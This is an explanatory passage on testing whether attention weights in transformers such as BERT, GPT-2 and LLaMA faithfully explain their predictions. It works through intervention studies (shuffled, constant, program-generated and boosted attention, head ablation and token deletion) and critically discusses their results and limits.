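*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of systems that detect faked speech, tests attention by intervening on the trained model. The same attention mechanism appeared faithful in one test condition, with a correlation of 0.62, but not in the other, where the correlation was −0.28 and could easily have been due to chance. This kind of test avoids comparing two models that may reach their predictions differently, because the attention weights and the measured effects come from the same model.

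## The same tests in transformers

The 2019 experiments altered a single set of attention weights, followed only by the output layer. A transformer computes attention many times, and most of these computations feed into later ones. Researchers who repeat the experiments in a transformer have to decide what else to let change along with the weights.

A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention mechanisms, called heads, that work in parallel. For every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of positions by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. Each position has its own attention distribution, so a head's weights for a text of T tokens form a T × T matrix. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it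 computes 144 such matrices per text.

Shuffling the attention weights would mean permuting every row of the attention matrix. In models that generate text, such as GPT-2, a row covers only the current and earlier positions. A shuffle has to stay within those positions, or the model would have access to the words it is supposed to predict.

Each transformer layer adds its attention heads' output to the vector it received, so information about a word can pass through the layer along this residual path without depending on the attention weights. Suppose the residual path contributes −3 to a sentiment logit, and a single head adds a weighted average of values between −1 and 1. The logit stays between −4 and −2, and the prediction stays negative, whatever the head attends to.

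### Holding everything else fixed

Jain and Wallace could keep the hidden states fixed because the encoder had finished before attention began. In a transformer, changing the attention weights in layer 3 changes the vectors that layer 4 receives, so layer 4 computes different attention weights too. An experimenter can allow this and keep only the learned parameters fixed, or can also freeze the attention weights in later layers at their values from the normal run.

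Recomputing the later layers' attention weights after a shuffle can give the opposite result from freezing them. Suppose an early head copies the evidence in "tedious overlong film" into the vector at "film", and a later head attends to "film" to collect it. If shuffling the early head's weights moves the evidence to the vector at "overlong", the later head may attend there instead, and the prediction stays the same. With its weights frozen, the later head would still attend to "film" and miss the evidence. Recomputing therefore shows whether the output depends on the early weights. Freezing shows what the early weights contribute through the later layers' usual attention, but it applies the later weights to vectors that would normally have produced different ones.

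Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a similar problem with removing whole heads. Some backup heads become active only when another head is missing, so removing a head can have a small effect because a backup compensates in a way it wouldn't in normal operation.

### Constant attention

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested transformers with attention that does not depend on the text. For each head, they averaged the attention matrices over many unlabeled texts and used the average for every input. They tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on six tasks. They froze the transformer's parameters and made predictions with a small classifier trained on the vectors from the transformer's layers.

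When Hassid and colleagues replaced every attention matrix, performance fell by 8% on average. When they replaced only half, choosing the heads that seemed to depend least on the input, it fell little or not at all. Better models tended to lose more performance. The losses varied widely between tasks, as the results for the smaller RoBERTa show. In the last column, all the attention matrices are zero, so the transformer processes each word by itself.

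| Task | Own attention | Constant attention | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The CoLA score is a correlation, so guessing scores 0. The others are accuracies or F1 scores. Hassid and colleagues write that no drop exceeded 20%, which is true in points, but RoBERTa's CoLA score fell by about a third.

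An average loss of 8% understates the importance of text-specific attention, because much of the performance does not come from attention. Constant attention recovers 0.32 of the 0.35 that the model loses without attention when finding names, but only 0.03 of 0.12 on MNLI. A model can often recognize names from neighboring words, and in about 90% of the constant matrices, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbors. MNLI requires comparing particular words in two sentences, which is consistent with the contrast that Vashishth and colleagues found between tasks with one text and tasks with two. However, performance also drops a lot on CoLA, which has only one sentence per example.

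With constant matrices, all texts of the same length have the same attention weights, so the weights cannot explain why one review is positive and another negative. An accuracy of 0.87 on SST-2 therefore shows that a classifier can judge most of these sentences correctly without text-specific attention. But the classifier learned from the altered vectors, so the result, like that of the uniform LSTM baseline, does not show whether a model trained with its own attention would make the same predictions if that attention were made constant.

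A head would rarely produce its own average attention pattern. If it always attends to the subject of the sentence, the average spreads the weight over all the positions where subjects tend to appear. But the average is a milder change than a shuffle, because it still gives more weight to the positions the head usually attends to.

*Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) reports a harsher version of the test, which makes attention uniform in one layer of BERT at a time. The paper measures how well the altered layer's output predicts brain recordings, so later layers can't affect the result. Uniform attention made the predictions worse for deep layers, except the last, but unexpectedly improved them for shallow layers with contexts of up to 25 words. The intervention also replaced the matrix that computes the values, so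 the change in attention weights may not explain the whole effect.

### Frozen patterns from another source

Wiegreffe and Pinter froze an LSTM's attention weights and imposed them on a simpler network. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, took the model they wanted to explain and imposed attention patterns from outside it. They had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention matrix from the text alone. Then they ran the transformer with the program's matrix in place of the head's own and let the later layers recompute.

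The fit score compares each pair of corresponding weights in the two matrices, and divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. A score of 0.7, roughly what the best programs achieve for GPT-2, means the matrices share about 82% of their weight.

When Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-fitting 25% of heads with programs, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. When they used programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% once 5 to 10% of heads had been replaced. Removing the heads altogether raised perplexity less.

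These models are evidently far from indifferent to their attention weights. But if a model predicts better without certain heads than with wrong patterns in them, most of the damage must come from what the wrong patterns add. Hayes and colleagues think that the first heads they replaced are largely attention sinks, which put their weight on the first token and contribute very little. A wrong pattern probably makes such a head pass on content from other words, which the later layers never normally receive from it. The 2019 objection to detached weights therefore applies fully to the wrong patterns, but much less to well-fitting programs, whose matrices are close to the model's own. (The categories also overlapped more than Hayes and colleagues had intended.)

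The models kept their performance on question-answering benchmarks with up to 30 to 40% of heads replaced by programs. Removing the same heads instead gave nearly the same results until about half of GPT-2's heads, or a third of TinyLlama's, were gone. Below those levels, the benchmarks do not show that the programs preserve anything necessary for the models' performance.

### Moving attention toward function words

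Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, redistributed attention in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models. In all of these, the average attention weight falls steeply with distance. Dangal and Shakya suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks act as relays for earlier context. If so, more attention to these function tokens should help. They added a constant to the tokens' attention scores s in every layer and head:

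α′ = softmax(s + B), where B_j = δ for function tokens and 0 for all others

At the largest value, δ = 2, a function token's weight grows by a factor of e² (about 7.4) relative to the weights of tokens whose scores are unchanged.

Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved. At a distance of five tokens, the mean weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-1B. The paper emphasizes the relative increases of 16% and 24%, but each increase is less than 0.3 percentage points of a head's total weight.

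The increases are also smaller than the formula suggests. If function tokens held 30% of the weight before the change, each one's weight should have grown about 2.5-fold. The starting values nearly equal those the paper gives for tokens in general, 0.0113 and 0.0110, so the reported averages may include all tokens at that distance. Dangal and Shakya did not check longer distances, where they say the absence of a benefit matters most.

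| Model | Runs | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | no significant improvement |
| LLaMA-1B | 2 | no significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 1.6 points better at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 worse at 40–90 |
| LLaMA-3B | 2 | up to 5.0 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention over distance is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. They do not separately define the outcome of this experiment, and their only formula for "degradation" describes the decline of attention weights, so it is unclear how directly the points measure predictions. Jain and Wallace also tested whether predictions stayed the same, which a lack of improvement does not show.

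Adding commas to the text worked better than adding attention. At a distance of 80 tokens, inserting commas between neighboring content words lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, while inserting random words at random places lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya argue that a new comma gets its own hidden state, whereas extra attention only reaches states that are already fixed. But they changed the attention in every layer, so the function tokens' states also changed from the second layer on, because they depended on the altered attention in earlier layers.

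A separate retrieval test supports the conclusion even less. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 90% in LLaMA-1B, which ranked the correct name first in 58.5% of trials, and by 82% in OPT, which did so in 84.0%. The model whose attention declined less did better, as one would expect if the decline were harmful, but Dangal and Shakya call these results the opposite of what the decline would predict.

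The added constant follows the same rule for every text, so it formally meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's demand for model-consistency, but nobody trained the other parameters to work with it. A model trained with the constant from the start might learn to use the relays, or it might learn scores that cancel the constant out.

### Changing the text instead of the weights

An experimenter can avoid detached weights entirely by changing the text and letting the model compute its own attention. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, took this approach with seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads, kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then measured how much of the original prediction remained:

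retained share = (score with kept tokens − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and gives an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, so these two words retain 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over the empty text, or 79%. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the attention-based set beats, and chance would give 50%.

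| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B, IMDb | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, inference | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, IMDb | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, inference | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| GPT-2, IMDb | 44.0 | 38.3 |

In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and task, attention's win rate was above 60%, the level Basu and Chakraborty call faithful, with both methods. In five, it was above 55%, their threshold for positive evidence, with only one of the methods. With deletion, gradients did worse than attention. Their win rate was below 50% in 14 combinations, compared with four for attention.

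The prompt's wording also mattered. Across five prompts for SST-2, the win rate of GPT-2's attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. With one prompt for the inference task, it reached 95.5%, although GPT-2 answered only 31% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing among three classes. A high win rate means that the highlighted words account for the model's prediction, which may be wrong.

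This test uses only attention that the model itself produced, but its texts are ones hardly anyone would write. Deletion turns the example into "gorgeous seductive", and replacement turns it into "gorgeous a seductive an". The 44-point gap for Llama on inference shows how much the result can depend on which unnatural text the model receives. The test also examines the highlighted words and does not establish whether the prediction depended on the attention weights, since a model could use the same words through its residual paths.

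### Removing heads and leaving the normal range

Kadem and Zheng argue that researchers should intervene on heads, rather than inspect attention weights, to get evidence of what a model uses. Researchers can form a hypothesis from a heatmap, but only a change in the model's behavior shows that a head matters. In the standard intervention, an experimenter sets a head's output to zero and measures how much performance drops. Kadem and Zheng also cite Basile and colleagues, who suppressed 32 heads associated with toxic language and reduced toxic outputs by 34 to 51%, much more than suppressing random heads did.

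This is good evidence that those heads influence the output, but it does not settle the 2019 question. Removing a head tests whether the output depends on it, while a heatmap is supposed to show which words led to a prediction. An important head may have a misleading heatmap if its values contain information from other positions. If two heads do the same work, removing either one alone has little effect, so both appear unimportant.

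Removing a head can also take the model further from its normal operation than shuffling does. Attention weights sum to 1, so a head always returns a weighted average of its values. If one component of the values lies between 2 and 5 at every position, no attention weights can make the head return 0 for that component. Mean ablation reduces this problem by replacing the head's output with its average over many texts. However, Kadem and Zheng note that this average can still be abnormal for an unusual text.

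*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a range of interventions often push internal values outside their natural distribution. The paper distinguishes harmless divergence from pernicious divergence, in which an intervention activates hidden pathways and so misrepresents how the model normally works. For example, a unit in a later layer might respond only to values above 5, while normal texts never produce more than 3. If altered attention raises the value to 6, the unit changes the output, although it plays no part in ordinary predictions. This could not happen in the 2019 classifier, which had no hidden layers after its attention.

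Pernicious cases are difficult to detect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags an altered value if its Mahalanobis distance from the normal values exceeds 2. This distance accounts for how much each component varies and how the components vary together. But for normally distributed vectors with 64 components, the typical distance is about 8, so the rule as printed would flag almost every ordinary value. The library then labels a flagged value pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the outputs, although a large effect may also be genuine.

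*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a way to test such detectors. It describes a small edit to a pretrained model that adds pathways without changing the model's natural computation on the benchmark prompts. Because the researchers know about the added pathways, they can tell which interventions give misleading results and score each detector on whether it finds those interventions.
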